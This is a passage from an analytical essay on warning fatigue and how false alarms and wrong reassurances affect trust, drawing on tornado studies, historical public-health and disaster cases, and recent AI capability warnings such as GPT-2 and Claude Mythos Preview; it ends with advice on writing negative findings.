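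|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 48% | 14% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms | 13% | 47% | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms slightly reduced people's response to a warning. These figures imply a false-alarm ratio of about 25% for the accurate system and 58% for the one with many false alarms. More than doubling the ratio lowered the average offer by about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations. People who got many false alarms still offered far more after a warning than without one.

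The stated probability generally mattered more than the history of errors. Offers rose with the probability, and people who had experienced many false alarms responded to it about as strongly as people with the accurate system. But every participant saw a probability, so this experiment can't show how much worse a plain warning would have done.

The effect of false alarms also lasted, since those in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in seasons seven to nine. But the experiment took only about ten minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would hold a false alarm against a forecaster for years.

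The experiments suggest that false alarms have a fairly small effect on later responses. A small effect fits the casualty data better than no effect would, and it fits the southeastern surveys better than the idea that people stop listening altogether. The effect's size in real life is still uncertain, because losing a few pounds in an online game is very different from facing a tornado.

### Repeated warnings and missed events

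Warning fatigue could also come from repetition alone, even if most warnings are accurate. Lim and colleagues tested something close to this by counting the warnings in each county. People in counties with more warnings were no less likely to have taken action. The coefficients imply that ten extra warnings over five years lowered the odds of acting by about 7% at most, and may have raised them.

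This is fairly good evidence against fatigue from a few warnings a year, but it reveals little about people who receive warnings every week. Counties with more warnings may also have more tornadoes, which could keep residents alert and hide some fatigue.

Each tornado warning also gives people the place and time of a new storm. The county data don't show how people respond to repeated reassurance, or to near-identical wording in one system card after another.

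Missed events could damage trust as well. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey and found that people who perceived more false alarms or more missed tornadoes trusted the Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning.

The survey can't show that the errors caused the distrust, because people who already distrust a service may remember its mistakes better. But Ripberger and colleagues also compared people's perceptions of accuracy with the record of warnings and tornadoes, and found that the perceptions partly reflected the record.

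In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, missed alarms had the opposite effect on behaviour. People who had experienced many of them offered to pay more for protection, whether or not there was a warning. They seem to have concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. They also gave less attention to the exact probability, which could lead them to overreact to a weak warning.

When a developer's negative finding proves wrong, readers may conclude that the developer tends to understate danger. They may then trust its next reassurance less but take its next warning more seriously. If they instead conclude that the developer doesn't know what its models can do, they may discount both. Participants in the experiment could easily reach the first conclusion because the errors mostly went one way. They could also learn from nine seasons in ten minutes, whereas a reader who remembers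 one system card that proved wrong has much less evidence.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

People usually know within the hour whether a tornado arrived. But outsiders may never be able to check a claim about a dangerous AI capability, since the absence of an attack does not show that a warning was wrong. Without such checks, nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI warnings.

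People will still form an impression of how often the warnings are false. They badly misjudged the false alarm rate for tornado warnings, even though they could see the weather for themselves, and their impression was related to how much they trusted the forecaster. With AI, they have less evidence to correct their first impression. Someone who distrusts AI companies could count every warning as false as soon as it appears.

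An AI warning can also look like a false alarm because it led to safeguards that worked, whereas a tornado warning has no effect on the tornado. Developers, unlike forecasters, sell what they warn about, so their warnings may look like advertising for a powerful product.

Weather and AI warnings also require different responses. A household can shelter for half an hour with little disruption, and the people inconvenienced are the same people at risk. A government that responds to a warning about AI may burden companies and users for years. This gives them a reason to call the warning false, so the modest effects in the weather experiments may understate how much a disputed AI warning could weaken the next one.

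If a developer warns that an AI model can find serious flaws in widely used software, outside researchers can confirm the flaws once programmers have fixed them, but they can't check warnings about biological weapons this way. For those, the developer could at least keep a public list of its past warnings and record whether later, better tests supported each one. Outsiders would then have something like the Weather Service's record of hits and false alarms, although sceptics would believe it only if the developer let someone else do the scoring.

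## What happened when officials' alarms and reassurances proved wrong?

Statistical studies of false alarms cover thousands of people but reveal little about how officials choose their words. Inquiries examine single events in much more detail, because investigators can read the memos and question the people who wrote them. Two of the six cases here are alarms about flu viruses that did far less harm than officials feared. The other four are statements that reassured people before or during a disaster.

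### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), a federal health agency, found swine flu in samples from four recruits, including the man who died. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. By March, doctors knew of 13 recruits who had fallen ill with swine flu, and blood tests suggested up to 500 had caught it. But nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside the base.

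*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report that the next administration's health secretary commissioned, describes how officials stated the danger in stronger terms as the news passed up through the government. When CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10, 1976, most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but kept these figures to themselves. Three days later, CDC's director, David Sencer, completed a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". On March 15, after meeting with Sencer, health secretary David Mathews told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

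Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. Few of the advisers expected it to be severe. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if spread and severity each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be very small. It would be one in 2,500, and even at 20% each it would be only one in 25.

President Ford was more careful in public. On March 24 he said that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be", but he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. His officials had told him the probability of a pandemic was "unknown". Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give a number, because they thought it unprofessional to put figures on a judgment.

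Russell Alexander, an adviser, had asked at the March 10 meeting what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, that this left Ford stuck. By summer the virus had still not reappeared, but his advisers could keep telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. They suggest that Sencer could have asked for the vaccine at once and made its use depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

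Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after their shots, and nine states suspended the programme. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day. Officials had expected coincidental deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they feared a warning would discourage people from being vaccinated.

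In late November, doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on December 16, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. CDC estimated at the time that vaccination had made the syndrome about eleven times more likely, though the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000.

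The case for acting had rested partly on a theory that pandemics arrive every eleven years, which the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had set out in the *New York Times* just as CDC was identifying the virus. Three decades later, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quoted the same newspaper as saying that a pandemic might be due, 37 years after the last one.

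### The pandemic of 2009

On June 11, 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus, which had reached 74 countries. In early data from Mexican hospitals, 58 of 899 patients became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, scientists advising the US president described a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The midpoint of that range, 60,000, was about five times the actual number of deaths.

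In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), Flynn (2010) wrote that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, and that the response had wasted public money and frightened people without good reason. PACE adopted the criticism the same month in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010).

Much of the dispute was about how the WHO defined a pandemic. Until May 2009, its website described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The new text said pandemics could be mild or severe. A WHO spokeswoman said the old description had been an error. But some European governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic, and critics suspected that the WHO had changed the definition to help the manufacturers. The WHO also refused to name the experts on the committee that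 had advised it.

An independent review committee replied in a report that appears in the World Health Assembly's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the report on the 1976 programme. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence. It also found that the WHO had not rushed its declaration, and had waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. It argued that critics could fairly judge the WHO only by "what was known at the time".

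The committee still criticised the WHO's communication. The WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread, and it had no consistent measure of severity that people could understand. It had changed its web pages without notice, which made a correction look like a cover-up. After declaring the pandemic, it stopped holding regular press conferences.

The word "pandemic" was therefore accurate by the official definition, but many people took it to mean a deadly disease. Governments may have understood it that way too, because they had spent a decade preparing for bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. If an AI developer revises a capability threshold shortly before reporting that its new model falls below it, the developer could cause similar suspicion unless it announces and explains the change.

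### British beef

Vets in Britain first identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Officials thought it very unlikely that people could catch it, and for years they told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its report, about 80 people had probably died from catching BSE.

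The BSE inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But the government had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", and its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, according to passages quoted in *Whitehall condemned over BSE*. The Telegraph quotes the inquiry's description of "an approach whose object was sedation".

Some of the reassurance left out a condition. The Telegraph reports that Sir Donald Acheson, a chief medical officer, had called beef safe without explaining that its safety depended on removing the parts of the cow that might carry the infection. Phillips told The Independent that the public had often heard the reassurance without this explanation. If slaughterhouses removed those parts carelessly, beef was less safe than people had been told, but shoppers had no reason to ask about it. Similarly, a low risk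 rating for an AI model can depend on its filters.

The statements also stayed the same when the experts' views changed. In 1990 a cat developed a similar disease, and scientists began to take the threat to people much more seriously, according to the BBC. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* quotes the inquiry as saying that "the public were never told that scientists' appraisal of that risk had changed". People who raised concerns were still told there was no evidence of transmission to humans, which may have been literally true for years while the reasons for worry grew.

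### The river at Grand Forks

In early 1997, after heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would peak at about 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city prepared for a flood two or three feet higher. In April the river rose to just over 54 feet, flooded much of the city and forced most of its roughly 50,000 people to leave.

The Weather Service had published two figures, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if the weather was average. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who studied the flood, found that people interpreted these numbers differently, and some took 49 feet as the maximum. Neither figure allowed for errors in the forecasting method. The statistician Nate Silver later used earlier forecasts to estimate a margin of error of about nine feet either way, which implied roughly a one in three chance that the river would overtop the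 defences.

Silver reports that the forecasters had left out the margin of error because they feared people would lose confidence in the forecast. In later experiments with official statistics, adding a range reduced trust little or not at all. At Grand Forks, the forecasters lost a lot of goodwill by leaving out the margin, since many residents and local leaders blamed them for the disaster. The Weather Service has since introduced river forecasts that give probabilities.

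Unlike the other reassurances, this forecast was itself a warning of a very serious flood. It became reassuring only when people compared its single number with the height of their defences. It is uncertain how much giving a range would have helped, because the city would still have had to decide whether to pay for higher defences that would probably not be needed, and it had only weeks to build them.

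### The earthquake at L'Aquila

For months before April 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, said he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and his warnings alarmed many people. On March 31 the national civil protection agency held a meeting of experts in the city. Before the meeting, in a phone call that police recorded, the head of the agency described it as a media exercise to calm the public.

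The experts discussed the risk cautiously. One seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. In a television interview before the meeting, however, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had said that the tremors were favourable because they released energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. His claim about energy was wrong, since a series of small tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, although the chance stays low.

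On April 6 an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outside after the tremors that night, but stayed at home because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

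Italy put scientists on trial over how they had assessed and communicated the risk of an earthquake, though many news reports said it was for failing to predict one. The only conviction that survived was that of the official who had given the interview.

### The WHO's message of January 2020

On January 14, 2020, the WHO posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of a new coronavirus in Wuhan. The WHO worded the post carefully, attributing the investigations to the Chinese authorities, calling them preliminary and saying only that clear evidence was missing. That day, a WHO expert, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters that limited transmission between people was possible. Six days later, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

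In May, President Trump wrote to the head of the WHO that the message had reaffirmed China's claim that the virus "could not be transmitted between humans". He then quoted the message in full, including the words that contradicted his summary. The qualifications had made the message defensible, but they didn't stop a critic from presenting it as a flat denial.

An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 made a fairer criticism. It concluded that the WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people, because other respiratory diseases spread that way. The message reported what investigators had found in about the first two weeks, but not how much they could have missed or what someone who knew about similar viruses would have expected.

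### Faults that recur, and where they don't fit

Four faults come up repeatedly, but none of them appears clearly in all six cases.

| | Provisional result heard as a conclusion | Missing error range or probability | Reassurance meant to prevent panic | No date or trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| H1N1, 2009 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
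| British beef | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Grand Forks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| L'Aquila | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| WHO, January 2020 | Yes | No | No | Yes, but corrected within days |

In several cases, people treated a provisional result as settled. In 1976, the government's own officials turned "possible" into "will", while in 2020 the WHO's critics removed the qualifications from its message. At L'Aquila, however, the official himself spoke with false confidence, in an interview that contained barely any qualifications.

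A range would have been most useful at Grand Forks, where the Weather Service could have calculated one from its record of past errors. No such record existed for BSE in 1990 or the coronavirus in January 2020, so a precise range would have been mostly guesswork. At L'Aquila, a number might even have reassured people further. The chance of a large earthquake in any given week was probably well under 1%, and many people would have taken that as a reason to go back to bed. They also needed to know that the chance had risen and that their old stone houses might not survive a strong earthquake.

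Officials clearly wanted to prevent panic over beef and at L'Aquila, but in the two flu cases they leaned toward alarm. A review presented to the World Health Assembly attributed this to the values of public health, in which people prefer "to err on the side of safety". A WHO adviser told Flynn that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little. This is a good reason to order vaccine early, but not to describe the danger as greater than the evidence suggests.

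Announcing a date for revision would have helped most in 1976 and during the BSE epidemic, when officials had months or years to reconsider. It would not have helped at L'Aquila, where the earthquake came six days after the meeting. At Grand Forks, forecasters raised their flood forecast in the last days, but the city had little time left to build defenses. In 2009 the WHO's emergency committee met regularly while the alert stayed at its highest level, so a schedule alone may not be enough. *Reflections* suggests asking in advance which evidence would change the decision, and what the new decision would be.

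### How much trust was lost?

There are few measurements of how these cases affected public trust, though people often describe them as disasters for it. Neustadt and Fineberg found that politicians, doctors and journalists in and around Washington remembered the 1976 programme as a fiasco, and expected critics to accuse CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. They were much less sure about the wider public, writing that the effects seemed small and that "nobody has good information". Harvard's online summary of their work nevertheless describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities".

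People's behaviour in 1976 also doesn't clearly show whether trust collapsed or survived. After the Pittsburgh deaths, polls showed that fewer people intended to get vaccinated. But weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million at the time of the scare to 6.4 million a month later, as more states got their programmes running.

Flynn's fear of "a plummet in confidence" after the 2009 pandemic was a prediction. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people in Switzerland in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. The 602 people who replied both times, only a quarter of those who received the questionnaire, reported moderate to high trust in the WHO and the Swiss government. The survey cannot isolate the effect of declaring a pandemic, because respondents had also lived through the vaccination campaign and the press coverage.

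van der Weerd, Timmermans and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*, ran sixteen telephone surveys in the Netherlands, with 8,060 people in total. They stopped in November 2009, before the Council of Europe began its investigation, so they can't show how people reacted to the accusation that the danger had been exaggerated.

The BSE inquiry concluded that the public "felt that they had been betrayed" and that "Confidence in government pronouncements about risk was a further casualty", as quoted in Parliament (Hansard, 2000). The inquiry's members had studied the case for years, and their judgment is probably right. But it doesn't show how many people lost confidence, for how long, or whether they ignored a later warning because of it.

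*The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, a study of 40 countries, found the clearest measured loss of trust. Trust in the WHO fell at the onset of the outbreak in 2020, more among men than among women. But the study links the fall to the outbreak as a whole. Frightened people may lose trust in a health agency whatever it has said, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the January 14 message caused.

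*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. When asked about statements by scientists and politicians, 35% said these had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 12% said more open, and the rest reported no change. Many of those who became more sceptical complained that officials' claims had not matched reality, or that they had heard the vaccine was 90% effective and then seen vaccinated people catch the virus.

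These were people's own explanations, given up to two years later, and the survey excluded anyone who had readily accepted the vaccine. The same participants ranked four descriptions of a vaccine. The fully transparent description was the first choice of 28%, and one that gave only the 90% figure was the first choice of 29%. Openness did not make the description more popular with this group at first, though it might still have protected trust once the bad news arrived, as it did in the experiments with contradicted announcements.

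*Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (Oxman, Selstø and colleagues, 2025) argues that hiding uncertainty can undermine trust in health authorities. The six cases are consistent with this but don't measure the effect. They are much better evidence that opponents will quote an institution's old statements against it, sometimes for years.

### The problem of hindsight

People remember these cases because they went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into an official who correctly said that a food was safe. Suppose officials word nine out of ten reassurances plainly and hedge the tenth, and the wording doesn't affect how often they are wrong or how angry people get. About nine out of ten of the famous failures will then be plainly worded, and plain wording will look dangerous to anyone who studies only the failures.

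Researchers would need a list of all plain reassurances, including the forgotten ones, to find out how often they work. Most series of small tremors end without a large earthquake. If the one at L'Aquila had ended that way, few people would remember the glass of wine, and De Bernardinis's advice might have spared thousands of people some sleepless nights, even though his explanation would still have been wrong.

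Hindsight distorts how we judge the alarms too. If swine flu had returned in the autumn of 1976, Sencer might now be famous for saving hundreds of thousands of lives, and Alexander's question might look like dangerous hesitation, even though the evidence available in March would have been the same.

One way to limit this problem is to compare what officials said with what they or their experts believed at the time. Mathews wrote "will" when most of the advisers privately put the probability at 2% to 20%. British officials repeated the same assurance after their scientists had become more worried. The Weather Service gave figures without a margin of error, although its past forecasts had often been wrong by several feet. An investigator could have found each of these mismatches before the outcome was known. An auditor could likewise compare a developer's negative finding with its staff's private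 estimates on the day of publication.

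## Are warnings about AI already being discounted?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision "an experiment" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

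The next day, The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). The phrase "too dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought". But OpenAI also drew criticism from EFF, a digital rights group, which warned about the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

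OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and the full model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Before November it had released only smaller versions to the public, so the lack of evidence did not show whether the worry about the full model had been mistaken. The Verge's headline, which Slashdot repeated in *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019), again attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to the company.

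Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He writes that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. He thinks OpenAI should have run more experiments. For example, it compared synthetic news articles with real ones but ran no tests to support its warning about impersonation. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged other people to build copies, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

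Writers now often tell the story without these details. The Decoder's 2026 article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* begins by saying that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and later says that the feared harms never materialised. The article leaves out OpenAI's doubts about the decision and the words "so far" in OpenAI's report on misuse.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it was giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their software before other developers built similar models.

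Anthropic published its evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working attack code). Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

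OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, guessed that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say".

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a more detailed case. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considers solid but incremental progress. The jump in the Firefox test was much larger, but the two results are compatible because the benchmark measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while the Firefox test measured whether it could write complete exploits. Newport also cites a security researcher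 who noted that the Firefox attack worked only with some common protections turned off.

Newport's other main evidence is an experiment in which eight existing models, all cheap and openly available, found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But as a reader pointed out in a comment on Newport's essay, AISLE, the company behind the experiment, had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Spotting a flaw in the right function is much easier than finding that function in a whole program. AISLE argues that good software can narrow the search automatically, and Anthropic's setup did give each copy of its model one file to focus on. Still, the experiment doesn't show that the models could have found the flaw on their own.

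A warning can be both true and good marketing. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

### What has become clearer since April

By late May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software and rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), 90.6% were real and 62.4%, or 1,094, were as serious as the model had rated them. The model's ratings had looked more reliable in the April sample of 198 reports, though the two samples may not be comparable. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with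 Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, which solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch concluded that the jump in the model's ability to write exploits was real and large. Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Glasswing's partners had also spent much more on looking for them.

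In October, researchers using a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report from Amazon that attackers were exploiting the flaws four days before disclosure. Several well-known sites went offline or stopped accepting posts while they waited for a fix. The discovery supports Anthropic's general warning that such models would make dangerous flaws easier to find, but it does not show that Mythos Preview was as far ahead of other models in April as Anthropic had suggested.

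Some sceptics point out that no visible disaster followed the April announcement. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* argues that this is weak evidence because safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to change their methods, and most breaches may go unnoticed.

Critics may remember how soon the next release came. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like this. Within three weeks it had released Claude Fable 5, a model from the same family, publicly, with safeguards. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards enough in that time, but a headline writer could easily write another story about a company releasing the AI it had called too dangerous.

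### The argument from past false alarms

At The New York Times's DealBook Summit in 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose described "a crying wolf problem" among people who warn about AI. He said others were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Many of those predictions were about future systems, so they have not failed yet. For example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show he was wrong until 2043. But nobody can ever prove an undated warning wrong, which gives readers a good reason to give it less weight.

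When earlier warnings really were wrong, a simple calculation shows how much this should count against a new one. Suppose a developer warns about 90% of dangerous models, but also about 30% of safe ones. If p is the share of models that are dangerous, the chance that a warning is right is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p))

If only 1% of models are dangerous, the warning is right about 3% of the time. If half of the models are dangerous a few years later, it is right 75% of the time, even though the developer is no better at judging its models. Someone who had seen most of the early warnings turn out to be wrong would be badly mistaken to expect the same of the later ones.

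Now suppose the developer warns about 90% of safe models too. Its warnings then contain no information, so readers should ignore them, but they shouldn't treat them as evidence of safety. In the later period, readers should still think there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, as they did before the warning.

Past false alarms are therefore a good reason to doubt a new warning if the same source uses the same method to warn of the same hazard, and the hazard has not grown. The GPT-2 episode only partly meets these conditions.

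| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic, whose founders include people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement |
| Hazard | Convincing fake text | Attacks on software |
| Evidence | A list of possible misuses and a study of synthetic news | Working exploits, and flaws that outsiders could later confirm |
| What followed | The misuses came mostly with later, better models | Reviewers confirmed more than 1,000 serious flaws |

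Newport makes a closer comparison, between two of Anthropic's own claims. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said the model had found over 500 exploitable flaws, and it later used very similar language about the "thousands" that Mythos Preview found. The source, hazard and method were all much the same. But Newport doesn't argue that the earlier claim was false, so this is an example of a repeated warning rather than a false alarm.

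The hazard is also growing quickly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. An accurate negative finding about last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's.

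Anthropic's own findings show how quickly this can happen. In March 2026, it wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A month later, it reported that Mythos Preview was very good at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues quoted the March statement themselves, although a sceptic could have used it to accuse Anthropic of changing its story. Quoting it made their warning stronger, because readers could compare Opus 4.6's two successful exploits with Mythos Preview's 181. The earlier finding could serve as a baseline because Anthropic had named the model, included the word "currently" and used a test it could repeat.

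### Who controls the evidence?

The critics' best point is that the company making the claim also controls the evidence for it. Anthropic chose which flaws to describe, and at first it withheld details of more than 99% of them because nobody had fixed them yet. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data Anthropic published in May and complained that the company "just says 'trust us'". He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. But as a commenter replied, nobody could be sure of his claim either without the missing data.

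Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were "difficult to verify" and offered a partial remedy. For some of the unpublished flaws, they posted a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. If the document changes, so does the code. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was August 20. Once a document is published, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic had it in April and hasn't changed it since. The hash can't show that the flaw is serious, or that the flaws Anthropic chose to describe were typical.

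Tests by outsiders are better evidence, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing and offered them and other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. The UK AI Security Institute has less reason to please Anthropic, but it still needed Anthropic to give it access to the unreleased model.

Newport concludes that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until outsiders have verified them. Anyone who accepts that should also apply it to reassurances. Under this rule, Anthropic's word is not enough to establish either that Mythos Preview is dangerous or that a later model falls short of CB-2.

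### Is the public tired of warnings?

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data cited in November, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If most people had stopped listening to warnings about AI, fewer would probably express these concerns.

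But the polls did not measure responses to a specific warning. People may worry about AI in general and still not believe a particular company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described resentment of AI as "building fast" in April. Someone who resents AI companies could easily tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, then dismiss Anthropic's next warning as an advertisement. A single poll also can't detect fatigue, because fatigue is a change over time.

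Most people also can't do much about a warning that a model can find software flaws. Those who can are mainly engineers and officials, and many of them took this one seriously. By late May, about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. In August, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare for such attacks, according to CBS News. They included OpenAI, whose chief executive had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing.

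The response was slower where it depended on volunteers. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A slow response to a warning is therefore not always a sign of indifference or fatigue.

### Are negative findings quoted against later warnings?

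The GPT-2 episode shows that people bring up an old warning when they hear a new one. There is less evidence that they use old negative findings to dismiss new warnings.

OpenAI's report of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" comes close to an example. Seven years later, The Decoder's article about Mythos Preview restated this as harms that "never materialized". But the article did not use the point to dismiss the new warning, because it argued that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had "real evidence".

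Another possible example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The institute had left tests on hardened and actively defended networks for future work, so "has not yet shown that it can" would have been more accurate. A sceptic could quote the "can't" against a later warning, but Help Net Security reported it alongside the model's strengths and did not use it to play down the danger.

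These two cases show how a negative finding can lose its qualifications, but they are weak evidence that negative findings undermine later warnings. For biological weapons, there has hardly been a chance to see whether this happens, because Anthropic has not yet announced that a model has crossed CB-2.

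## How should a negative finding be written?

A negative finding should answer eight questions, in roughly the order a sceptical reader would ask them.

| What to state | Why | What the advice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The exact ability and the user | A model may fail at one kind of attack and succeed at another | Tests whose results differ widely by task |
| The result, with its upper bound or interval | No successes does not mean a success rate of zero | Mathematics, and experiments on trust in ranges, though none with a range that starts at zero |
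| The elicitation effort and its known gaps | Better tools or more attempts can turn failure into success | Tests of the same model with different setups |
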